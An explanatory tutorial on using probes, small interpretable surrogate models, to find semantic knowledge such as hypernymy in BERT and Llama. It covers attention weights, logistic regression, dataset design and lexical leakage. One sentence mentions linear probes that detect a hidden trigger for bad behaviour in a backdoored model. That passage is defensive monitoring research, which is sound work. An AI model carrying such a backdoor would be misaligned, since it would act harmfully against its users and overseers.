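# Using interpretable surrogate models to find semantic knowledge in pretrained language models

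## What an interpretable surrogate is and what it can be asked

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Nobody gives it a dictionary, yet it can often complete "a raven is a kind of" with "bird". Researchers want to know what inside the network corresponds to this knowledge. The main obstacle is the network's size. Most of this research is on BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its smaller version has 110 million adjustable numbers, and no one can find the relation between ravens and birds just by reading them.

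An interpretable surrogate is a model that a researcher studies in place of a much larger network because it has few enough parts for a person to inspect. The researcher leaves the large network unchanged, records some internal signal while it processes text, and trains the small model to predict a property of meaning from that signal, such as whether one word names a kind of the other. When the training labels come from people, as they usually do, researchers call the small model a "probe".

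### Tokens, layers and attention weights

BERT works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. In BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and 12 layers rewrite these vectors in turn. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Hidden states depend on context, so "bark" gets a different one in a sentence about a dog than in a sentence about a tree. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT mainly by selecting 15% of the tokens in each text, masking most of those, and adjusting the parameters so that the final hidden states predicted the original tokens.

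A token's vector can only come to reflect its context if something carries information from one position to another. In BERT that job falls to attention, the mechanism at the center of the transformer design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Every layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. For each token *i*, a head turns the incoming vector into three new ones, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, using multiplications whose numbers the network learned in pretraining. The head then compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and converts the results into attention weights with a function called the softmax:

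$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(s_{il})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

*n* is the number of tokens in the text, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of the key vectors. Dividing by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>* keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights from each token add up to 1. For example, if each word in "Ravens are birds" is one token and the scores from "ravens" to the three words are 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The head's output for "ravens" is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

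An attention weight belongs to an ordered pair of tokens, so the weight from "ravens" to "birds" and the weight from "birds" to "ravens" are different numbers. In models of the GPT family, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so only one of the two weights is available. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, which gives each ordered pair 144 weights. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) joined these weights into one list, the pair's attention vector. Researchers most often train surrogates on attention vectors or hidden states.

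### Training the small model, then studying it

In *Attention Understands Semantic Relations*, Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2022) describe a "two-stage workflow". They first built an easily readable model on top of BERT to extract facts, such as Moscow being the capital of Russia. They then analysed BERT "through the proxy of this model".

The first stage needs a set of labelled examples. The researcher runs each one through the frozen network, stores the chosen signal, and fits the small model to predict the label from that signal. "Frozen" means that the network's parameters don't change while the small model learns. If they did, the training would teach the relation to the network, and the surrogate would measure the effect of that training instead of what the network learned in pretraining.

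A study of hypernyms, words for a more general kind, shows what this looks like in practice. Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, took noun pairs such as raven and bird from a psychological collection of the features people associate with everyday concepts. They put the pairs into sentences like "I like ravens and other birds", recorded the attention weight from the first noun to the second in every head, and gave the resulting 144 numbers to a logistic regression. (The paper names BERT-large as its model, but a grid of 12 layers by 12 heads fits BERT-base; the large version has 24 layers of 16 heads.)

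Logistic regression is about as simple as a trained model gets. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products together with a constant called the intercept, and converts the total, the logit, into a probability. With three heads in place of 144, the whole calculation fits on two lines. Suppose the heads give the pair raven/bird the weights 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10, and training has produced the coefficients 3, −2 and 1 and the intercept −1. Then

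$$z = 3(0.40) - 2(0.05) + 1(0.10) - 1 = 0.2$$

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

The surrogate gives "a raven is a kind of bird" a probability just above one half. For raven/crow, which are both kinds of bird, the heads might give 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. The logit is then −1.2 and the probability about 0.23, so the surrogate predicts that a raven is not a kind of crow. Training adjusts the four constants so that these predictions match the human labels as closely as possible.

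In the second stage, the researcher examines the trained surrogate. In the toy case, a high weight in head 1 makes the relation more probable and a high weight in head 2 makes it less probable. Raising the first weight from 0.40 to 0.50 would raise the probability from 0.55 to 0.62. A network with millions of parameters can't be read this easily. But most of the method's difficulties arise because the coefficients describe the surrogate, and BERT may never compute this sum or anything like it.

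Using a surrogate is easy to confuse with two related methods, prompting and explaining single predictions. Prompting, such as having BERT fill in the blank in "A raven is a kind of ___", tests the network's output but does not show where or in what form the network holds the information. Tools such as LIME explain a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it, whereas a surrogate captures a regularity across many examples. The terminology adds to the confusion, because *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) lists "surrogate models" under the explanation of predictions but uses the phrase to mean simple models that approximate the network as a whole.

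### Where the method comes from

Probing is older than BERT. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, regardless of the sentence). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the same idea to image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer, called these "probes", and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

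In Alain and Bengio's experiments on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the error of the probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The error fell because the information became easier for the probes to use. Its amount could not have increased, since each layer computes its output only from what the previous layer passed on. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person who needed to run away. Here, a property is called decodable when a given type of surrogate can predict it from the signal. The type must be specified because a more powerful surrogate can decode more.

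Attention weights became an input to surrogates in 2019. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained a weighted sum of the attention from all 144 heads, in both directions, to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A version that also used word embeddings was right for 77% of words. Coenen and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on the attention vector. One predicted whether any grammatical dependency linked two words, with 85.8% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), and the other predicted which of 30 types the dependency was, with 71.9% accuracy. Chizhikova and colleagues extended this work from syntax to meaning in 2022, using the surrogate as an explicit proxy.

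### What counts as semantic knowledge

Syntax is how words combine into a sentence, and semantics is what the words and the sentence mean. "Ravens are birds" and "Ravens are people" have the same syntax, but one is true and the other false because their meanings differ. Sentences with different syntax can also describe the same event. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" have different grammatical subjects, but the dog does the chasing in both.

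Surrogate studies look for several kinds of semantic knowledge. Lexical relations, such as that between "raven" and its hypernym "bird", hold between word meanings regardless of the sentence. Semantic roles record who did what to whom. BERT has partial knowledge of these roles. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reports a fill-in-the-blank study in which the model rated "to tip a chef" below the correct "to tip a waiter" but above "to tip a robin". Factual relations link particular things in the world, such as a country and its capital, and can't be learned from the meaning of the word "capital" alone.

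Research on semantics is less common than research on syntax. López-Otal and colleagues reviewed 160 papers, published up to October 2024, that examined the internals of unmodified pretrained models. Of these, 113 covered syntax, 82 covered semantics and 38 covered morphology, the study of word forms, with some papers covering more than one. Roughly three quarters of the 160 used probing. Most of the models studied were old. BERT and its single-language variants appeared in 122 papers, and the Llama family appeared in none. This is partly because methods that need access to a model's internals take a lot of computation on large models and can't be used on closed ones.

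A larger review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), covers 337 papers up to July 2025, but only on syntax. The reviewers found that phenomena on the border between syntax and semantics, such as negation and pronoun reference, had received little attention. They also found that probing had declined, with studies that probed BERT-like models falling from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They suspect that growing awareness of the method's limits, particularly Belinkov's critique, is responsible.

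### Four claims that a good score might support

Belinkov points out that a surrogate's score depends jointly on the surrogate, the labelled examples, the network and the network's training data, which limits what a researcher can conclude from a high score. Early papers took a high score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. It helps to separate four claims, roughly in order of strength, because each needs its own test.

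The most modest claim is that the property is decodable. Regneri and colleagues' logistic regression sorted sentences into true hypernym pairs, false ones at the same level of generality (raven/person) and sister terms (raven/crow). It was right 75% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. An above-chance score on examples the surrogate has not seen is enough to support this claim, and for some purposes decodability is all that is needed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes simple linear probes that almost perfectly separated triggered from ordinary inputs in a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A monitor only has to detect the state, whatever role the detected signal plays. A low score, however, may mean that the property is absent, or only that this type of surrogate could not extract it.

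The stronger claim that pretraining put the information there does not follow from the score. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% on the features of its random layers. An untrained network can scramble its input in a way that makes it easier to classify. Regneri and colleagues conclude that the transformer learned something that regularly goes with hypernymy. Their comparisons between sets of word pairs make that plausible, but the claim also requires a comparison with an untrained copy of the same network.

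The next claim is that the result holds for new words and new contexts. Testing it requires holding back whole words and whole sentence patterns from training. A surrogate trained on many true pairs ending in "bird" may learn to detect traces of that word in the signal and classify any pair with those traces as true. It would then score well on any test that repeats the word, without having learned anything about kinds in general. Pairs can also repeat across sentences. Regneri and colleagues put each noun pair into five sentence patterns, so a test sentence can easily contain a pair from the training set unless the researcher keeps them apart.

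The most ambitious claim is that the network uses the information when it predicts words. The two stages provide no evidence about this, since they don't involve the network's own task once the researcher has recorded the signal. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues which shows that probes can find information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still predict the property from the networks' representations.

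More recently, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) compared 32 models and found that the syntactic features extracted by probing failed to predict how well the models did on targeted tests of grammar. Graichen and colleagues see a similar mismatch across the literature. Of 147 probing studies, 85% report success, and this rate is much the same for every phenomenon, even though the models' actual performance varies a good deal between phenomena. There is no obvious reason to expect probing to be more reliable for semantics.

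To support a claim that the network uses the signal, a researcher has to change the signal and check whether the network's predictions change. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed do this. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses, then following it with an intervention. Even a successful intervention would not settle the claim about new words, because a network might use information about ravens but have no comparable information about rarer birds.

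## Choosing the semantic property and the word pairs to test

A surrogate learns whatever best separates the examples with one label from those with another. If all the true pairs in a dataset consisted of animal words and all the false pairs consisted of furniture words, a surrogate could score perfectly just by recognising animal words, and the score wouldn't show whether it had learned about hypernyms. The meaning of a good score therefore depends largely on the examples, which researchers have to choose before they record anything from the network.

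Some properties are hard to test because the examples give the answer away. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) uses pairs of dictionary definitions to test what models know about relations between words. It leaves out synonyms because they share a definition, so a model could identify them just by matching the two texts. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) keeps synonyms but removes pairs like "bird" and "birds", which are two forms of one word.

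### Where the labels come from

Most studies of lexical relations take their labels from WordNet, a database of English words developed at Princeton University. WordNet groups words into about 120,000 sets of synonyms, called synsets, each of which stands for one sense. "Crane" belongs to one synset as a bird and to another as a machine. Links between synsets record, for example, which senses are more general than others and which name parts of others.

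A researcher who uses WordNet as the answer key assumes that meaning divides into separate senses, and that one sense either is or is not a kind of another. WordNet also has flaws. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, point out that its senses are so fine-grained that its hypernyms don't always match intuition, and that it does not list "boat" as a hypernym of "yacht". A surrogate that correctly classed yachts as boats would therefore be marked wrong.

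Another difficulty is that WordNet's labels apply to word senses, while the network receives words. The label "true" for crane/bird is wrong if the sentence is about a crane on a building site. Using only nouns with a single sense avoids this problem but excludes much everyday vocabulary. Cao and colleagues instead took their words from SemCor, a collection of 352 articles in which human annotators marked the WordNet sense of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb.

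Feature norms come from psychology. Researchers give people the name of a concept, ask them to list its properties, and count how many people list each one. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, describe the most widely used set, which covers 541 concrete objects and keeps a property if at least 5 of 30 participants listed it. They also collected a British set, in which 23 of the 30 people who described a turtle wrote that it has a shell, 10 that it is a reptile, and only one that it is cold-blooded.

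Norms therefore record what comes to mind, which is much less than what people know. This helps a researcher who wants relations that probably appear in a network's training text. But a property missing from the norms may still be true, so a dataset that used every unlisted property as a negative example would wrongly label "turtles are cold-blooded" as false. Hypernym studies need the entries that name a category, such as "is a bird". Psychologists don't normally count these as true semantic features, and Devereux and colleagues removed them before analysing their data.

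For factual relations, researchers can use Wikidata, a public database in which volunteers record facts as triples, such as (Moscow, capital of, Russia). The triples are not tied to any sentence, so a researcher who wants to train on real text often has to assume that a sentence mentioning both Moscow and Russia expresses the fact. But "Russia's president left Moscow on Tuesday" mentions both and does not state that Moscow is the capital. Facts also change, so a triple from today's Wikidata may contradict the text BERT learned from in 2018.

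Semantic roles depend on the sentence, and their labels can come from meaning graphs. An annotator represents a sentence as nodes for events and participants, with links labelled by role. An active sentence and its passive version get the same graph. Anyone who trains a surrogate on these graphs accepts the annotation scheme's list of roles, and usually its assumption that each sentence has a single correct reading.

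### What the negative examples decide

All of these sources supply true pairs, but a surrogate also needs false ones. A surrogate that separates raven/bird from raven/table may have detected hypernymy, or only that ravens and birds appear in similar texts while ravens and tables don't. Random false pairs like raven/table can't distinguish between these explanations.

Regneri and colleagues built their false pairs to rule out two explanations of this kind. They began with every pair labeled "superordinate" in the 541-object norms, including raven/bird and raven/animal. For each true pair, they used WordNet to make two false ones. They made the mismatched pair by replacing the hypernym with a sister term (a word with the same parent in WordNet), so raven/animal became raven/person. They made the sister pair by replacing the hypernym with a sister of the specific noun, which gave raven/crow.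 When several words were available, they chose the most frequent to avoid effects from rare words.

The second noun in the mismatched pairs is at the same level of generality as in the true pairs, and the two nouns in the sister pairs are about as similar in meaning as those in the true pairs. Regneri and colleagues put all the pairs into five sentence patterns that normally express hypernymy, some stating the relation outright ("ravens are birds") and others only implying it ("I like ravens, particularly because they are birds"). This produced 3,425 sentences per set, or 685 pairs. They discarded sentences in which BERT's vocabulary split one of the nouns into pieces, because attention to a piece of a word is not comparable with attention to a whole word.

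The logistic regression's accuracy of 0.75 was for sorting sentences into all three sets. Regneri and colleagues also trained it on two sets at a time, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. It reached 0.88 for true against mismatched pairs, 0.84 for true against sister pairs, and 0.85 for mismatched against sister pairs.

These scores rule out some simple explanations. If the surrogate had detected only similarity, it would have confused raven/bird with raven/crow. If it had detected only how general the second noun is, it would have confused raven/animal with raven/person.

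### Hypernymy or absurdity?

The false sentences are also absurd, as in "I like ravens and other people", so the surrogate may have learned to recognise strange sentences rather than hypernymy. Regneri and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and their data give some reason to take it seriously. Averaged over all the sentences, attention from the first noun to the second seemed lower in the true set than in either false set. They suggest that high attention here may reflect how unexpected the combination is.

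They reply using the two false sets. They judge "I like ravens and other crows" to be about as wrong as "I like ravens and other people". A surrogate that detected only strangeness could not tell these sentences apart, but theirs did so with 0.85 accuracy. They conclude that the attention weights reflect more than whether a sentence is reasonable, and that the two false sets differ only in how abstract the words are.

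The reply is good evidence that the surrogate detected something besides strangeness, provided that the two sets really are equally strange. (A researcher could check this by comparing the probabilities that BERT assigns to the words.) It is weaker evidence for hypernymy, because the two false sets differ in similarity as well as in abstraction, by design:

| Set | Example | Is the second noun general? | Are the nouns similar? |
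|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | raven/animal | Yes | Yes |
| Mismatched pairs | raven/person | Yes | No |
| Sister pairs | raven/crow | No | Yes |

A surrogate with a rough measure of each column could sort all three sets without any information about what is a kind of what. Let *G* be 1 if the second noun is general and 0 if it is not, and let *S* be 1 if the nouns are similar and 0 if they are not. A logistic regression could then compute

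$$z = 2G + 2S - 3$$

True pairs get a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Mismatched and sister pairs both get a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27. The two measures together separate true pairs from the other two kinds, though the pairwise scores show that neither measure does so alone.

False pairs such as raven/reptile would make a harder test, because "reptile" is general, fairly close in meaning to "raven", and wrong. Some of the mismatched pairs may already be like this, since the sisters of "bird" in WordNet include "reptile" and "mammal", but the paper gives no separate score for them. Regneri and colleagues also found mislabeled pairs in the false sets, such as spatula/tool and barn/shelter, which most people would accept as true, and left them in. Such errors are more likely to have lowered the scores than raised them.

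### Lexical leakage

A more serious concern is how Regneri and colleagues divided the sentences between training and testing. They describe no rule for keeping the same word or pair out of both sets. Each pair appears in up to five sentences, always with the same label. If 20% of the sentences go into the test set at random, the chance that the other four sentences containing a test sentence's pair all go there too is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. Nearly every test sentence would then contain a pair that the surrogate had already been trained on with its correct label.

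Even if training and test sets share no pairs, they can still share single words. This is lexical leakage, and it lets a surrogate succeed by memorizing those words. Attention weights carry traces of the words in a sentence. For example, the weight from "ravens" to "birds" depends on the key vector for "birds", which will resemble the key vector for "birds" in other sentences. The procedure for making mismatched pairs may have made these traces especially useful to a surrogate. Since it picks the most frequent suitable sister of each hypernym, it would tend to replace "animal" with "person" repeatedly. A surrogate could then learn that sentences ending in "animals" are true and sentences ending in "people" are mismatched, and ignore the first noun.

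Researchers knew about this shortcut before BERT existed. In 2015, Levy and colleagues found that classifiers that detect hypernyms from static word vectors tended to learn which words are typical hypernyms instead of comparing the two words. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) cite this study in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*.

Adding a reversed copy of each word pair does not stop a surrogate from memorising which words are likely hypernyms. Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained surrogates on static embeddings to predict which word in a pair is the hypernym. To prevent memorisation, they added a reversed copy of every pair with the opposite label, so north/direction also appeared as direction/north. A surrogate then can't score well by always choosing the same position. But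 "direction" is the hypernym in both copies, so a surrogate can still memorise it as a hypernym and choose it wherever it appears. Klubička and Kelleher kept test pairs out of the training set but not the individual words, so their scores of about 0.9 (where 0.5 is chance) may partly reflect memorised words.

Ravichander and colleagues measured how much difference shared words make in BERT, in a different experiment from the one Belinkov describes. They used only the nouns with a single sense in WordNet from a collection of 576 nouns in nine categories, including birds, insects, vehicles and tools. They placed each word of a pair in its own sentence from Wikipedia and recorded BERT's output vectors for the two words. The surrogate received both vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product. It was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 300 units, so it could learn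 more complicated rules than a logistic regression.

The false pairs used a wrong category from the same broad group, such as robin/insect, so similarity alone would be little help. In the easier version of the test, the specific nouns were new to the surrogate but it had seen the category words in training. Its accuracy was 92.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the harder version both words were new, and accuracy fell to 58.5%. (Cao and colleagues, in their summary of this experiment, reverse the easier version and describe the category words as the new ones.)

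The surrogate probably reached 92.8% by learning nine separate categories. Levy and colleagues' shortcut does not explain the score, because the surrogate got 48.4%, no better than guessing, when Ravichander and colleagues gave it only the category word. After seeing many birds paired with "bird", however, a surrogate can learn what the vectors of birds have in common and recognise a new one. This tells us something about BERT, whose vectors for robins evidently resemble its vectors for other birds. The best static embeddings reached only 62.5% on the same test. But a surrogate that has learned only nine categories cannot tell whether a word belongs to a tenth, so it has not learned the general relation of one thing being a kind of another.

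It is harder to say whether BERT's vectors lack a general hypernym relation. When both words were new, BERT scored 58.2%, about the same as the best static embeddings. But the surrogate had at most nine category words to learn from, and fewer once some were set aside for testing, which is very few for learning a general relation. The three test sets for the harder version contained 563 pairs in total. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against trusting scores from leaky datasets than evidence that BERT's vectors lack the relation.

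### Building a sound dataset

The safest way to prevent leakage is to divide the vocabulary before dividing the pairs. Each word goes into either the training group or the test group, and different forms of a word, such as "leg" and "legs", go into the same group. The researcher then discards any pair with one word in each group. If a quarter of the words go into the test group at random, about 9 in 16 pairs remain for training, 1 in 16 remain for testing, and 6 in 16 are discarded. Hypernyms make this loss worse because a few general words occur in so many pairs. For example, moving "bird" to the test group removes every pair with "bird" from training.

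Recent studies accept this drawback, but their results still vary widely. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, and Cao and colleagues both took pairs from WordNet, separated the words in this way, and studied Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Diera and Scherp's surrogate recognised 75% of hypernym pairs at the best layer, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among their five classes. Cao and colleagues report a score of 0.25 for hypernyms, which is their surrogate's F1 score minus that of a surrogate trained on random vectors. The F1 score combines the share of predicted hypernyms that are correct with the share of actual hypernyms that the surrogate finds.

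The two figures are on different scales, which partly explains the gap between them. The tasks also differed. Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence and averaged the hidden states of the whole sentence. Cao and colleagues took the two words from different sentences because they worried that words appearing together would offer a shortcut. Separating the vocabulary removes one source of inflated scores, but a researcher still can't quote a figure for "hypernymy in Llama" without describing the dataset behind it.

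False pairs should resemble the true ones in everything except the relation, including generality, similarity, word frequency and part of speech. Diera and Scherp kept WordNet's overall mix of 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives. But WordNet organises adjectives largely by antonyms and gives them no hypernyms, so a surrogate could gain some accuracy by recognising adjectives. This may partly explain why antonyms were the easiest relation in all three models they tested. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by using only nouns. A reversed pair such as bird/raven is the closest match, since it contains the same two words, and can test whether a surrogate has learned the direction of the relation.

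A quick way to check the matching is to train the surrogate on only one word of each pair, as Ravichander and colleagues did with their category words. If it still does better than chance, the labels can be partly predicted from single words. Each attention weight involves two words, so the nearest equivalent is to train a classifier on only the identity of the second noun.

The dataset should also include some rarer words. Feature norms tend to supply well-known pairs, and testing only those can't show whether a model has more general knowledge or is recalling phrases from its training text. Ravichander and colleagues had BERT fill in the blank in sentences like "A robin is a ___", choosing from the nine categories. It was right for 67.5% of the nouns overall, but for 78.3% of those that appear on Wikipedia in the form "[noun] is a [category]". They suspect that BERT was partly recalling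 such phrases.

The sentences around the words also affect the results. Hanna and Mareček prompted BERT-base for the hypernyms of 863 nouns, and its top prediction was correct 16.2% of the time after "is a type of" but 48.3% of the time in "a ___, such as". Ravichander and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.1% when they changed the singular "A robin is a ___" to the plural "Robins are ___", and that BERT was correct on both versions for only 36.6% of the nouns. These results are for BERT's output, not for surrogates, but they suggest that a single pattern could easily make the network look more or less knowledgeable than it is. A dataset should have several patterns, at least one of which should appear only in the test set.

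Patterns that express the relation also produce an absurd sentence for every false pair. Diera and Scherp largely avoided this problem by using neutral patterns, such as "Consider A and B together", which are as acceptable for ravens and people as for ravens and birds. But a neutral sentence gives the network less reason to work out whether a raven is a bird, so a low score is harder to interpret.

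Finally, the proportions of the classes should be close to those in the text where the surrogate will be used. Equal classes make accuracy easy to interpret, but they don't show how many false positives a surrogate would produce in ordinary text, where most pairs of words have no such relation. Even a large dataset can have unrealistic proportions. Cao and colleagues collected 500,000 unrelated pairs of word senses and 9,625 related ones, but unrelated pairs made up only 18% of their 2.7 million examples. This is because each related pair occurs many times in their texts, and they counted every combination of occurrences as a separate example.

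## Choosing the internal signal and the simple model

After preparing the word pairs and sentences, the researcher chooses which numbers to record from the network and what kind of surrogate to train on them. These choices depend on each other. Attention weights already compare two words, so a very simple surrogate can use them to predict a relation. Hidden states contain more information, but each describes a single token, so a surrogate needs extra parts to compare two of them.

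### What each signal contains

BERT-base's 144 attention weights for a pair of tokens, or 288 in both directions, contain fairly little information about which words are involved. A weight of 0.4 could occur between "ravens" and "birds" or between "hammers" and "tools". The weights still depend somewhat on the specific words, but a surrogate trained on them has much less to memorise than one trained on hidden states.

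Attention weights are awkward because they are shares of a fixed total. In the earlier example, the scores from "ravens" to the three words of "Ravens are birds" were 0, 1 and 2, and the weight on "birds" was 0.67. If the sentence had a fourth token with a score of 2, the weight on "birds" would fall to 0.40, even though "ravens" and "birds" would match as well as before.

A researcher can avoid this by recording the scores before the softmax, since each score depends only on the query of one token and the key of the other. But adding 5 to every score from "ravens" would leave all its attention weights unchanged, so the average of a token's scores has no effect on later computation. A surrogate could still use that average to make predictions, unless the researcher first subtracts it from the token's scores.

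Neither signal takes account of the value vectors, which hold the content that a head passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output for token *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the incoming vector of token *j* and *f* turns it into a value vector and then applies the head's output matrix. They measure each token's contribution by the length of α<sub>ij</sub> *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*). A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4. A token with a weight of only 0.2 but a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8, twice as much.

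Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and found that attention heads often put large weights on punctuation and special markers, but that the transformed vectors of those tokens tended to be short, so the tokens contributed little. They also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with its German source. At the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest contribution gave an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for choosing the word with the largest weight.

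However, scaled attention has a drawback for studying hypernyms. The length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of 0.75 with word rarity, compared with 0.06 for the attention weights. Since "animal" is a much more common word than "raven", a surrogate trained on scaled attention might learn to identify hypernyms by their frequency. Matching the true and false pairs for frequency is therefore especially important with this signal.

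A researcher can keep the whole vector of a head's contribution instead of reducing it to its length. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this on factual relations in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Each model saw a sentence with two names blanked out and then wrote the completed text. They recorded the signal just before the model produced the second name, and trained a linear surrogate on five examples of each of five relations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the surrogate identified the correct relation 91.1% of the time using separate contributions from each head, and 86.8% of the time using the full attention state, in which the heads are no longer separate. Guessing would give 20%.

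When Popovič and Färber kept only the part of each contribution that came from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to 64.6%. Most of the useful information evidently came from elsewhere in the text, such as the words "mother of". Recording only the attention between two names may therefore miss the words that express the relation. This matters less for hypernyms, which hold between the words themselves, but even there much of the signal may come from the phrase "and other".

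Hidden states are the richest of these signals and the best choice for properties of a single word. To tell word senses apart, Coenen and colleagues averaged BERT-base's hidden states for each sense in a labelled corpus, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. This method achieved an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. Attention weights are much less suited to this task because each one describes a pair of tokens.

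Hidden states contain the word itself, so lexical leakage is a greater danger with them than with attention. For syntax, at least, using attention instead may lose little. Clark and colleagues note that their surrogate's 77% is close to the 80% that another study obtained from hidden states, though the two studies measured somewhat different things. The same may not be true of meaning, so a careful study would train surrogates on both signals and compare them.

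### From one head to all heads

The simplest way to use attention is to look for a single head that marks the relation. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues did this for semantic roles in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). They used FrameNet, a database of sentences in which annotators link a word that evokes a type of situation to the participants in that situation. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "agitated" evokes an emotion and "he" is the person who feels it.

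Many heads simply attend to the next or previous token, so Kovaleva and colleagues excluded sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart. They also excluded sentences of more than 12 tokens, which are more likely to describe several situations. That left 473 sentences. For each head, they took the highest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged these weights. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209.

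Kovaleva and colleagues rightly call this "limited evidence". They say both averages are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but if that percentile refers to the 144 averages, one or two heads would exceed it whatever the heads did. They also report no comparison with other pairs of words in the same sentences. A head that attends strongly to any pronoun would score well on "He was becoming agitated" without marking a semantic role.

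They also tested whether the two heads mattered by taking versions of BERT further trained on seven language-understanding tasks and disabling one head at a time, making it attend equally to every token. Disabling either of the two heads did not reduce accuracy on any task. This is evidence that the further-trained models did not depend on either head alone. It doesn't show whether the original BERT uses these heads to predict words, or whether one can compensate for the loss of the other.

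Clark and colleagues found stronger specialisation in grammar. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier whose prediction for a word is whichever other word receives the most attention. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. But no head was good at grammar in general. The best one was right only 34.5% of the time when predicting which word each word depends on.

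One of their tests was closer to semantics. It measured coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the president" and a later "she". Given a later expression, one head picked out a correct earlier one 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple system of handwritten rules. When the later expression was an ordinary noun phrase, the head was right 58% of the time, compared with 40% for a method that looked for the same main noun, so the head was probably doing more than finding repeated words.

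Since different heads specialise in different relations, Clark and colleagues next trained a surrogate on all of them. It calculates the probability that word *j* depends on word *i* as

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left( w_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ji} \right)\right)$$

Here α<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight from word *i* to word *j* in head *k*. Training adjusts *w<sub>k</sub>* and *u<sub>k</sub>*, one for each direction of attention. The ∝ means that the surrogate divides each result by the total for all candidate words, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With only 288 adjustable numbers, the surrogate was right for 61% of words.

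A head that is good at linking determiners to nouns is of little use for a verb, so their other surrogate lets the importance of each head depend on the words:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left( W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, \alpha^{k}_{ji} \right)\right)$$

The vectors *v<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are static embeddings of the two words, and ⊕ joins them into one list. *W<sub>k</sub>* and *U<sub>k</sub>* are now lists of numbers that convert the embeddings into a coefficient for head *k*. For "the" and "cat", the surrogate can rely mostly on the determiner head. This version reached 77%. Some of its success comes from the embeddings, since a small network that used only embeddings and the distance between the words reached 58%.

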